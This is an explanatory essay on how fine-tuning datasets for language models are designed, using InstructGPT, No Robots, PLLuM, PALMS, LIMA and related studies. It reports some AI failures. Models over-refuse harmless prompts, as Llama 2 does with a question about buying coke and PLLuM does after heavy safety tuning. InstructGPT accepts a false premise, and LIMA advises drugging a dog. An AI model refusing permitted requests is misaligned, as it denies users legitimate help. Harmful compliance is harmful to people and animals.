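InstructGPT handled French better than one would expect from how little of it was in the training data. The researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it wrote one. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with three more ideas for stories. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code, which was also rare in its training data. However, it often replied in English to requests in other languages. The researchers only looked at examples of these abilities and did not measure how often it succeeded.

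Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT, "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" It replied that there were many theories, and that "some experts" believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. They suspect that the model accepts false premises because few of its training prompts contained one.

One plausible reason for the difference is that writing a French story, like writing an English one, means doing what the prompt asks, and GPT-3 could already write French. Correcting a false premise conflicts with that behaviour. Thousands of demonstrations in which a labeller accepts the question and answers it will, if anything, train the model to accept false premises, such as that eating socks has benefits. On this view, a gap is most dangerous where the right answer departs from the pattern in the rest of the data. The researchers did not test this, and two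 anecdotes are thin evidence.

The ten categories would not have revealed the problem, because the question about socks counts as open question answering, which had a sizable 12.4% share. A developer would notice the gap only by counting prompts with false premises separately.

A high count of examples can also mislead. About a quarter of the demonstrations contained explicit constraints, yet InstructGPT performed worse when a prompt combined several, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Demonstrations with several constraints may have been scarce, which the label would not show because it also covered prompts with only one. Or the model may have handled such requests poorly regardless of how many examples it was trained on.

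### The comparison with FLAN and T0

Ouyang and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on whether the mix of categories affects quality. FLAN and T0 are large collections of public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, with an instruction added to each example. The researchers fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 separately on each collection, using about a million examples. From each run they kept the version that their reward model scored highest, which in both cases had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number in InstructGPT's demonstration set.

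On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The prompts explain only part of this gap, because InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning. Against the model trained on demonstrations alone, which is a fairer comparison, FLAN won 29.8% of the time and T0 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse", which seems to understate the difference. FLAN and T0 still beat plain GPT-3, and they performed about as well as GPT-3 with carefully chosen worked examples in its prompt.

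More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues think the main problem was the choice of tasks. Researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can mark, but classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect public datasets contain too little variety within each task.

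This is good evidence that a large collection of unsuitable examples can be less useful than a small suitable one. It is weaker evidence about the mix of categories, because the datasets also differed in other ways. For example, many answers in FLAN and T0 are short labels or phrases. The judges also came from the team that wrote the demonstrations, so they may have favoured a model that answered as they would have. To isolate the effect of the mix, a developer would need the same writers to produce two sets of equal size that differ only in the proportion of each category.

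### Choosing the categories

To look for gaps systematically, a developer can draw up a list of categories (a taxonomy), sort a sample of prompts into them and count the prompts in each. The developer then sets quotas, commissions answers to fill them and tests the trained model on each category separately. Every later step depends on the list, and several developers have used InstructGPT's instead of writing their own.

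For its Dolly dataset, Databricks invited employees to write prompts and answers in eight categories, seven of them from InstructGPT and one free-form. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the seven as brainstorming, classification, closed and open question answering, generation, extraction and summarisation, which leaves out chat and rewriting. About 5,000 employees took part, according to Willison in *Free Dolly*, and wrote an average of three pairs each. Databricks asked them not to use any website except Wikipedia, so the passages they summarised or asked questions about presumably came mostly from there, while a real user might paste in an angry email or a lease. Jin, Mehri and colleagues at Amazon likewise started from 1,000 human demonstrations in six categories inspired by InstructGPT's (*Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*,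 2023).

The No Robots dataset copies InstructGPT's proportions as well as its categories. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* lists 4,560 examples of generation, 1,240 of open question answering and 1,120 of brainstorming, out of 10,000. These shares exactly match InstructGPT's 45.6%, 12.4% and 11.2%, and the other categories match to within a tenth of a percentage point. The one substantive change is that No Robots has 350 coding examples in place of InstructGPT's "other" category, which made up 3.5%. No Robots seems to have 350 coding examples because that was the size of the category they replaced, not because anyone had measured the demand for coding.

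The No Robots card says only that Hugging Face modelled the dataset on InstructGPT's, but the match is too close to be accidental. Hugging Face used a description of OpenAI's early customers as a quota for another developer's model. These were among the few published figures available to a developer without users of its own. But they came from a test page and from customers skewed towards OpenAI's own contacts, and No Robots appeared a year after ChatGPT had brought in a much broader public.

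A developer can also sort prompts by language, as the volunteer-built Aya dataset does with its 65 languages. Ten task categories in each language would make 650 combinations, so Aya's roughly 204,000 pairs would come to only about 310 per combination, even if they were spread evenly.

*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki et al., 2025) describes a much finer taxonomy. PLLuM is a family of Polish models funded by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. More than 50 university graduates on employment contracts wrote or adapted the human part of its training data. The team started with a short, improvised list of mostly factual questions and short pieces of writing. It later added dialogues, because a single exchange cannot show the model how to stay in a role or handle a task that the user explains over several turns.

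The list eventually grew to 12 types and 126 subtypes. Generation alone has about 40, including cover letters, complaints and horoscopes. Another subtype, "embedded false thesis", would have covered the question about socks. In the team's published sample, each example is also labelled with one main topic and up to two others.

Knowledge questions make up 43% of PLLuM's human-written examples and generation 25%, whereas InstructGPT's two question-answering categories together made up 15% of its reward-model data. The difference may partly reflect PLLuM's aim of building models that knew Polish language and culture. It may also partly reflect the material available, since the team adapted nearly 6,500 examples from three existing English datasets of questions and commonsense claims. The team had to correct many of these because they were simplistic or wrong.

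Even 126 subtypes can leave gaps in coverage. In a Polish email, the line after the greeting starts with a lower-case letter if the greeting ends in a comma, and no comma follows the closing phrase. The Polish emails in PLLuM's pretraining text were inconsistent about both rules, and early versions of the models switched between Polish and English conventions. The problem was visible in the models' output, but counting Polish prompts or requests for emails would not have revealed it. Fewer than 100 well-written emails were enough to correct it.

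### Counting, setting quotas and testing

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.3% of the requests a model will receive contain a false premise. A developer who collects 10,000 demonstrations in proportion to use will get 30 with a false premise. The number a category needs varies and can be surprisingly small, but if the developer considers 30 too few and sets a quota of 200, the category will appear 6.7 times as often as it does in use. The extra 170 demonstrations reduce the rest of the dataset by less than 2%. But a minimum of 200 for each of PLLuM's 126 subtypes would require 25,200 demonstrations, so a developer with a detailed taxonomy and a budget for 10,000 has to decide which rare categories get extra demonstrations.

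The developer also has to notice the category in the first place. If someone tags a random sample of 1,000 prompts, the chance that it contains no false premises at all is

```
(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05
```

or about 5%. A 95% chance of finding at least one sounds reassuring, but the sample will contain only three on average, and it would not be strange to find one or six. The developer's estimate of the share could easily be 0.1% or 0.6%. With a sample of 10,000, it would usually fall between 0.2% and 0.4%.

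Tagging mistakes can distort a count more than a small sample does. Suppose a person or a model tags 10,000 prompts and finds all 30 that contain false premises, but also wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary prompts. Those roughly 100 false alarms raise the count to about 130, more than four times the true number, and the developer may conclude that the category needs no quota. Rereading the flagged prompts would correct this with fairly little work. If the tagger had missed some false premises, finding them would take much more work, because they could be anywhere among the other 9,870 or so prompts.

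The sample of 1,278 human-written examples that PLLuM's developers published shows how far quotas can depart from natural proportions. Questions about the model's identity, such as who made it, account for about 1% of the full human-written set. The sample contains 68 of them, whereas a strictly proportional one would contain about 13, fewer than two for each of the eight identity subtypes. Knowledge questions fall from 43% of the full set to 6% of the sample. Pęzik and colleagues call the sample representative, which is true of the range of tasks but not of their frequency. A developer who copied its proportions, as Hugging Face copied InstructGPT's, would get a very different mix from the one used to train PLLuM.

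Quotas can also set a maximum. PLLuM's developers automatically converted existing language datasets into prompts and answers, which is fast but produces very repetitive examples. They normally took at most 1,000 examples from each source so that the repetition would not make the models worse at conversation. OpenAI's limit of about 200 prompts per customer served a similar purpose.

Developers set quotas by number of prompts, but if they average the training loss over tokens, longer answers carry more weight. For example, 200 answers that correct a false premise contain 8,000 tokens if they average 40 tokens each. A hundred stories of 500 tokens contain 50,000, so they carry about six times as much weight. A category of short answers may therefore need a larger quota than its importance alone would suggest.

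Once the model has trained on the new demonstrations, the developer needs to test each important category separately, with enough prompts to tell a real improvement from luck. An overall score can miss changes in a small category. InstructGPT's main test set had 3,196 prompts, so a category with a 0.3% share would supply about ten of them, and the model could fail all ten with little effect on its average.

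PLLuM's results show why models need testing even when a category of training data seems to cover a risk. About 3% of its human-written examples are labelled "adversarial", but the 11 subtypes consist mostly of awkward or defective prompts, such as random text, missing attachments and confusing role-play. Under the guidelines for generation, writers were also supposed to avoid crime, drugs and violence. When the team tried 18,656 harmful prompts on the four models trained on these data, the models gave unsafe answers to 71% to 79% of them, according to an automatic classifier. The figures had been 73% to 80% before this training.

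The team dealt with harmful requests at a later stage, using more than 40,000 annotated examples that heavily emphasized safety. Unsafe answers fell to about 1%, but the largest model's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 5.2%. A developer who fills one gap this thoroughly should therefore retest neighbouring categories, because the model may apply its new behaviour to requests that only look similar.

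Some gaps revealed by testing can't be filled by adding demonstrations. Pęzik and colleagues on the PLLuM team tested their models with 600 questions about Polish language and culture. Meta's instruction-following version of its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 47.8%. When the PLLuM team instead trained the base model on their Polish examples, it scored only 38.7%. It scored 65.2% when they continued its pretraining on a large body of Polish text before using the same examples. Without the extra Polish text, two of the three smaller models also scored slightly lower than their developers' own versions, and all three scored far higher with it. The demonstrations covered Polish tasks well enough, so the gap came from too little Polish text in the base models' pretraining.

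## How few demonstrations it takes to fill a gap

PLLuM's developers needed a large body of extra text to improve their models' knowledge of Poland, but fewer than 100 emails to correct how the models punctuated a greeting. Other researchers have also achieved large effects with tiny sets of demonstrations. Such sets work best when the base model already has the necessary knowledge and skill and only has to learn when to use them.

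### Eighty answers from a professional writer

The year before InstructGPT, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI tried to change how GPT-3 responded to sensitive questions. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, they picked eight categories, such as health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, they wanted the model to treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards of it.

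The researchers then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Only ten questions targeted sensitive categories in which the model had done badly, and the other 70 covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the model's output was no better than her writing and tended to be more biased.

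Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They trained the largest model on each answer twice, in batches of four, for a total of 40 updates. For comparison, they trained control models on 100 passages of ordinary well-edited prose, such as encyclopedia entries.

The test consisted of five new questions in each category, and every model answered each question three times. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The table gives the average scores for the largest model.

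| Category | Base GPT-3 | After 80 demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

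When asked how to treat cancer, the base model recommended a diet of meat and fat and warned that oncologists know nothing about nutrition. The fine-tuned model advised seeing a doctor and listed surgery, chemotherapy and radiation as possible treatments. Larger models improved more than smaller ones. The largest model lost little of its general ability; its biggest drop was about two percentage points, on six-digit addition.

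Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80 demonstrations. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the model drew on pretraining text that already expressed similar attitudes. They point out that, if so, the method would work less well for a culture that rarely appears in that text.

The gains may also depend on what the ten targeted questions covered. Solaiman and Dennison published five of them. Two of these are about what makes a person likeable or beautiful and belong to the category that improved most. None of the five concerns terrorism or sexual consent, where the model improved least. But the other five are unpublished, and the base model already scored higher on terrorism than in any other category.

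The experiment's control passages were not answers to questions, which weakens the comparison. A base model often continues a question instead of answering it, so some of the improvement may come from training on 80 examples of calm, to-the-point answers, whatever position they took. A set of neutral answers would have been a better control. The control models did produce less toxic text than base GPT-3, but more than the models trained on the 80 answers. Solaiman and Dennison also give no scores for a model trained without the ten targeted answers, so the experiment cannot show how much those ten contributed.

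### LIMA's thousand examples

Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tried to build a general assistant by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote another 200 and adapted 50 from a public dataset. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of answer, so they filtered out Stack Exchange answers that used the first person or were very short.

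The set has few examples but a lot of text. Its answers contain about 685,000 tokens before trimming, estimated from the average length for each source. InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations have much shorter answers, which total about 555,000 tokens.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These percentages include ties, so GPT-4 won outright in 57% of comparisons. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-written answers. The comparison used only one answer per prompt from each model, and Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA was less robust than commercial models.

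LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples, none of which was a conversation. When the researchers held ten conversations with it, it kept track of earlier turns surprisingly well, but in six of them it failed to follow a prompt within the first three exchanges. The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, edited another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained the base model again on all 1,030 examples. Excellent replies rose from 19 of 42 to 35 of 46, and failures fell from 15 to one.

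Six demonstrations were enough to fill a narrower gap. LIMA could not reliably produce answers with a specified structure, such as a summary in bullet points. The researchers added six demonstrations in various formats, including a product page with set headings. The model could then write a marketing plan for a coffee shop under five headings the user had chosen, although no demonstration contained a marketing plan.

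Both results come from very small tests. The researchers graded the conversations themselves, and they tried the format examples on only "a few questions". A drop from 15 failures to one is too large to be luck, but the evidence for the six format examples is mostly anecdotal.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues took LIMA as evidence for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, the base model can already write like an encyclopedia, an angry forum user or a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning makes it write like the assistant. If this is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

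*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the idea a dominant perspective and cites, among other evidence, research showing that fine-tuning mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also tested quantity directly by training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasingly large samples from Stack Exchange. A sixteenfold increase did not improve the helpfulness of the model's answers, as graded from 1 to 6 by ChatGPT. The grading instructions reserve the top mark for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and they do not mention checking facts. If fine-tuning teaches format quickly, scores on a test that rewards format will level off early, even if the model is still improving in other ways.

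### Tasks on which more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with more objective scoring. They did the research at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the answer. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets that started at 100 examples and went up to 10,000 where enough data existed. Accuracy roughly followed the formula

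```
P = a · D^(1/b)
```

where `P` is the percentage correct, `D` is the number of examples, and `a` and `b` are constants fitted to each model and task. A larger `b` means that extra data help less. The table gives the fitted values for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with the improvement they imply. An improvement of 35% means that accuracy is multiplied by 1.35.

| Task | b | Improvement from ten times as many examples |
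|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 35% |
| Questions needing several steps | 7.77 | 34% |
| Following instructions, trained on Conifer | 11.90 | 21% |
| Following instructions, trained on Dolly | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 10% |

For mathematics, the formula gives about 36% correct after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. It cannot hold indefinitely, because it would exceed 100% at around 280,000 examples. The two instruction-following rows also show why coverage matters. Raghavendra and colleagues measured both with the same benchmark, which tests whether answers obey explicit constraints. Conifer's prompts contain many constraints and Dolly's contain few, so more Dolly examples provide little relevant practice.

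The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes and found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. The hypothesis therefore seems right about format. A developer who only glanced at the answers might think 100 examples were enough, because even the wrong answers would have the right layout.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on LIMA's thousand examples and compared it with a version trained on a thousand mathematics problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of the GSM8K test right, and the mathematics version got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging instructions from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. GPT-4o can evidently prefer a chatty, well-organised wrong answer to a terse correct one, which weakens the evidence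 from any study that relies on this kind of preference.

These results rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that a small set of examples brings a model to its best performance on any task. They do not show that the model learned its mathematics during fine-tuning, since it may already have been able to solve the problems and become more consistent. The disagreement is partly about what "capabilities" means, because a base model that solves a problem once in ten attempts could be said to have the ability or to lack it.

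A definition that avoids the word comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how much information a developer has to add to a pretrained model to reach a given score:

```
C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }
```

Here `T` is the task, `δ` is the target score, and `θ` is the pretrained model. `P` is a computer program, `P_θ` is that program with access to the model, and `len(P)` is the length of `P` in bits. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is that a pretrained model allows a short program to do many tasks that would otherwise require a very long one.

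The researchers could not calculate this minimum, so they searched for short programs that worked. None of their three pretrained models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, scores levelled off only when programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

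So both sides could have good evidence. A little information can produce most of the improvement, while the last few percentage points may require vastly more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' figure of 545 bytes counts only the finished program, so it doesn't estimate how much writing a developer has to buy. A developer may have to collect and try many examples to find the few that work so well.

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, looked at which part of an answer is useful for training. All their answers were model-written. For each token, their method compares the probabilities from a finished assistant with those from its own base model, and picks the token whose probability has risen by the largest factor. If both models give "Paris" a probability of 0.50, it has no advantage. If the assistant gives "Sure" 0.40 and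 the base model gives it 0.05, its probability has risen eightfold, so the method picks "Sure". (A further rule excludes tokens that the assistant considers unlikely.)

They generated answers to about 250,000 prompts with each of three assistants and trained three other models on each set. In all nine pairings, the resulting model beat one trained on the assistant's ordinary answers on WildBench, a test based on real conversations. It won in only five pairings on MT-Bench, a much smaller test. An AI judge rated the two sets of answers about equally good, so better writing probably does not explain the gain. The result fits the view that fine-tuning mostly teaches behaviour, but AI judges also scored these tests and may have missed the kind of reasoning errors that Raghavendra and colleagues counted.

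### When a gap closes without examples

Sometimes a developer can fill a gap without writing any examples for it, as InstructGPT's handling of French and code suggested. Zhou and colleagues measured the same effect in a small test of LIMA, using 20 prompts unlike anything in its training set, such as a request for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin. They rated nine answers excellent and seven acceptable, and four failed. In their main sample of 50 prompts, most of which resembled something in the training set, six answers failed.

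In these tasks, as in InstructGPT's French story, the model only had to do what the prompt asked. Familiarity from pretraining was not enough for the question about eating socks. InstructGPT accepted its false premise, even though GPT-3's training data presumably included many corrections of mistaken beliefs.

LIMA failed in a similar way on harmful requests. Its training set included 13 prompts to which the researchers wrote full or partial refusals. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten malicious ones, and Zhou and colleagues note that it did worse when the bad intention was implicit. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep the dog quiet, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. That request looks much like an ordinary request for advice,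 which LIMA had learned to answer.

PALMS suggests that a few examples can overcome this tendency. One of its test questions asked why Muslims are terrorists. Base GPT-3 accepted the premise and attacked Islam. The fine-tuned model replied that the vast majority of Muslims do not engage in terrorism, although none of the published demonstrations contains a similar question. Solaiman and Dennison chose to print this answer because its score was close to the average for its category, so it is probably not unusually good. But it is a single answer from a different model, and Ouyang and colleagues did not report training InstructGPT on a small set of demonstrations that correct false premises.

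Conversation and structured formats fall in between. LIMA could often handle a second or third turn of conversation without example dialogues, and training on 30 made it much more reliable.

### Variety or quantity

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for many examples of a few tasks or a few examples of many tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange set produced a significantly better model, but the researchers acknowledge that the two websites also differ in other ways.

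In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) removed those differences by inventing an artificial task. In each example, the model had to replace one string of letters with another. Given "mississippi" and the rule "iss becomes art", the correct answer is "martissippi". A program can work out every answer, so neither people nor language models had to write any.

Researchers trained small models from scratch on a million examples and varied only the number of different rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though they saw more than 3,300 examples of each. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules handled new ones well, with fewer than 1,000 examples of each.

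The rules also had to be varied in kind. Models trained only on rules with a restricted pattern, such as repeated letters, failed on rules with less regular strings. Combining several patterns helped if there were enough rules. Spreading the examples unevenly across rules did little harm with 10,000 rules. With only 1,000, a heavily skewed spread left so many rules with hardly any examples that accuracy fell sharply.

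*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), an earlier study of the same question, reached similar conclusions. It also acknowledges that an artificial set-up ignores what models learn in pretraining, so 300 is not a reliable estimate of how many tasks an assistant needs. Zhang and colleagues' small models had to learn what it means to follow an instruction, while GPT-3 and LLaMA had already been trained on many questions with answers and exercises with solutions. That pretraining is probably why 80 demonstrations had such a large effect in PALMS.

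Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a pretrained model, Mistral 7B. They gave it 50,000 examples of applying algebraic rules, such as rewriting a² − b² as (a + b)(a − b) inside a longer expression. The more rules the examples covered, the better the model applied rules it had not seen. Too much variety can hurt a specialist model, though. In a separate test on harder versions of familiar rules, adding some unrelated rules improved accuracy, but replacing too much of the relevant material reduced it.

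These results make InstructGPT's few-shot prompts look less valuable than their number suggests, because the researchers reused each instruction in several training examples.

### When refusals spread to harmless requests

A small set can also change behaviour outside the gap it was meant to fill. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that several popular instruction-following models readily produced harmful content. Adding a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the fine-tuning data, made LLaMA substantially safer without a significant loss on standard tests of ability and helpfulness. With too many, the model began to refuse harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones.

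Researchers call this exaggerated safety, or over-refusal. *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model reacted badly to the question "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Presumably the model associated "coke" with cocaine, though "a can of" makes the meaning obvious to a person.

The training loss helps explain how this can happen. Suppose every training prompt that contains the word "kill" is paired with a refusal. The model can lower its loss on all of them by refusing whenever it sees the word, without distinguishing requests about murder from requests about weeds. If the developer adds a demonstration that explains how to kill weeds, the same shortcut raises the loss on that answer. The developer therefore needs both dangerous prompts and harmless prompts that look dangerous.

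No single number of refusal demonstrations is safe for every model. LIMA's 13 were too few to make the model reliable, Bianchi and colleagues had good results with a few hundred, and PLLuM's 40,000 or more left its largest model noticeably more likely to refuse harmless prompts. These projects used different models and tests, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can matter a lot, because most requests are harmless. If 1% of requests are harmful and the model refuses all of them, along with 5% of the harmless ones, it will refuse about five harmless requests for every harmful one.

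## What a small group of writers passes on to the model

If a few hundred refusals can change how a model treats harmless questions, a few dozen writers can presumably influence everything else it writes. The training loss determines how closely the model imitates each writer, and in an idealised case one can calculate this exactly.

### The mixture that imitation learns

Suppose several people write answers to the same prompts. Writer `i` supplies a share `w_i` of the answers, and gives answer `y` to prompt `x` with probability `p_i(y | x)`. Anyone who draws an answer at random from the pile will then get `y` with probability

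```
m(y | x) = Σ w_i · p_i(y | x)
```

Statisticians call `m` a mixture. The average loss of a model `π` on this pile is

```
−Σ m(y | x) log π(y | x) = H(m) + KL(m ‖ π)
```

where the sum on the left runs over all possible answers. `H(m)`, the entropy of the mixture, depends only on the writers, so training cannot change it. `KL(m ‖ π)`, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the mixture's. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model produces every answer exactly as often as the writers did, careless answers included.

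In an invented example, five writers differ in how much they write and how well.

| Writer | Share of answers | Average quality, out of 7 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 5 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 6 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 6 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Mixture | 1.00 | | 5.20 |

A perfect imitator averages 5.2, although the two best writers average 6. It does not blend the five styles into one. Instead, 45% of its answers resemble those of B or C, and one in 20 resembles E's. Dismissing E would raise the average only to 5.37, because A's answers carry so much weight. (A developer can also try to pick out the better answers, which a later section discusses.)

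A model writes one token at a time, so to match the mixture it has to keep track of whose answer it seems to be writing. Suppose E begins half of her answers with "Well," and the other writers begin 1% of theirs that way. Before the first word, there is a 5% chance that the answer will be one of E's. After "Well," the chance is

```
(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72
```

so the perfect imitator will now carry on in E's manner 72% of the time. Learning to recognise the writers lowers the loss, even if the training data never name them.

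Real training only approximates this. A developer usually buys one answer per prompt, so the model must infer from similar prompts what the other writers might have written. Each writer's share also varies by subject. If D answers all the requests for poems, the model's poems will resemble D's, even though D wrote only a tenth of the dataset.

### Whether models recognise writers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this effect in BERT, an early language model that chooses between answers rather than writing them. They used three datasets with a record of who wrote each example. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and in CommonsenseQA, 132 people wrote 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge. MNLI is far larger, with 402,517 sentence pairs from 380 writers. For each pair, the model has to decide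 whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

Adding the writer's identity to each example raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. A similar rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance.

The researchers then removed the names and trained BERT to predict which of the five most prolific writers, if any, wrote an example. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA writers. It scored 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the MNLI writers.

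They also held out five minor contributors at a time from BERT's training data and tested the model on those contributors' examples. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. Each held-out group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but accuracy was lower for all five groups. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

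To check whether some people simply write harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the five most prolific writers in each dataset and moved 10% to 30% of one writer's held-out examples into the training set, without making that set larger. On both question-answering datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. Such a small change would not have helped so much if the questions were just hard, so BERT must have been adapting to the way each person wrote. The same change made little difference on MNLI, perhaps because of its size and because a few people dominated it less.

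InstructGPT's demonstration set was slightly larger than CommonsenseQA and had fewer writers, which seems to favour the same effect. But GPT-3 is far larger than BERT, and choosing the right answer to someone's question is a different task from imitating that person's prose. The experiments show that writers have habits a model can detect and use, even in a single question, but not how strongly those habits come through in a chatbot's answers.

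### Habits that begin in the instructions

Writers who work separately may still share habits if they all read the same instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 datasets built by crowd workers, most of them for question answering. They identified the most common word pattern in the sample questions from each set of instructions. On average, 72.7% of the samples followed that pattern, as did 60.5% of the questions the workers then wrote.

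In MC-TACO, a dataset that tests common sense about time, all the sample questions about duration used the pattern "How long". So did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although they could have asked "What is the duration of" or "For how much time". In another dataset, Quoref, the main pattern was asking for the name of a person or thing. About 36% of the sample questions did this, compared with about 59% of the finished questions.

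"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so some of the overlap probably comes from the task. To test this, Parmar and colleagues collected questions for MC-TACO and Quoref using instructions that contained no examples, and the dominant patterns became much less common.

Hiring more writers does not dilute a habit that comes from the instructions. The instructions shift every `p_i` in the mixture formula in the same direction, so the average shifts too. If a developer's sample answer opens by complimenting the user's question, 10,000 writers may copy the compliment as readily as 40. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection of examples from a growing pool. Only adding more examples may not work, since Quoref and four other datasets in which workers amplified the pattern in their examples had relatively many examples.

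The researchers also trained two sizes of the T5 model only on questions that followed the main pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. On the six datasets where they tested both sizes, the smaller model's average score was about 16% lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger model's was about 8% lower. This is some evidence that larger models depend less on surface patterns in a question. It is less reassuring about demonstrations, where the pattern is in the answer and SFT trains the model to reproduce it.

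### Nigerian English and two generations of Llama

A group of writers may also share a dialect. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) uses a natural experiment from March 2024, when Scale AI's data-labelling platform Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerian labellers worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1, their English might have influenced only the earlier model. Chooi skipped Llama 3, which Meta released only about six weeks after the cutoff.

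Chooi gave the same test prompts to four models: Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and the version of each that Meta had trained as an assistant. He compared their output with about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and a much larger sample of American English. For each body of text he counted bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words such as "it is". He then measured the distance between two sets of bigram frequencies, `P` and `Q`, as

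```
JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M) ),   M = ½ (P + Q)
```

This is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for texts that have no bigram in common.

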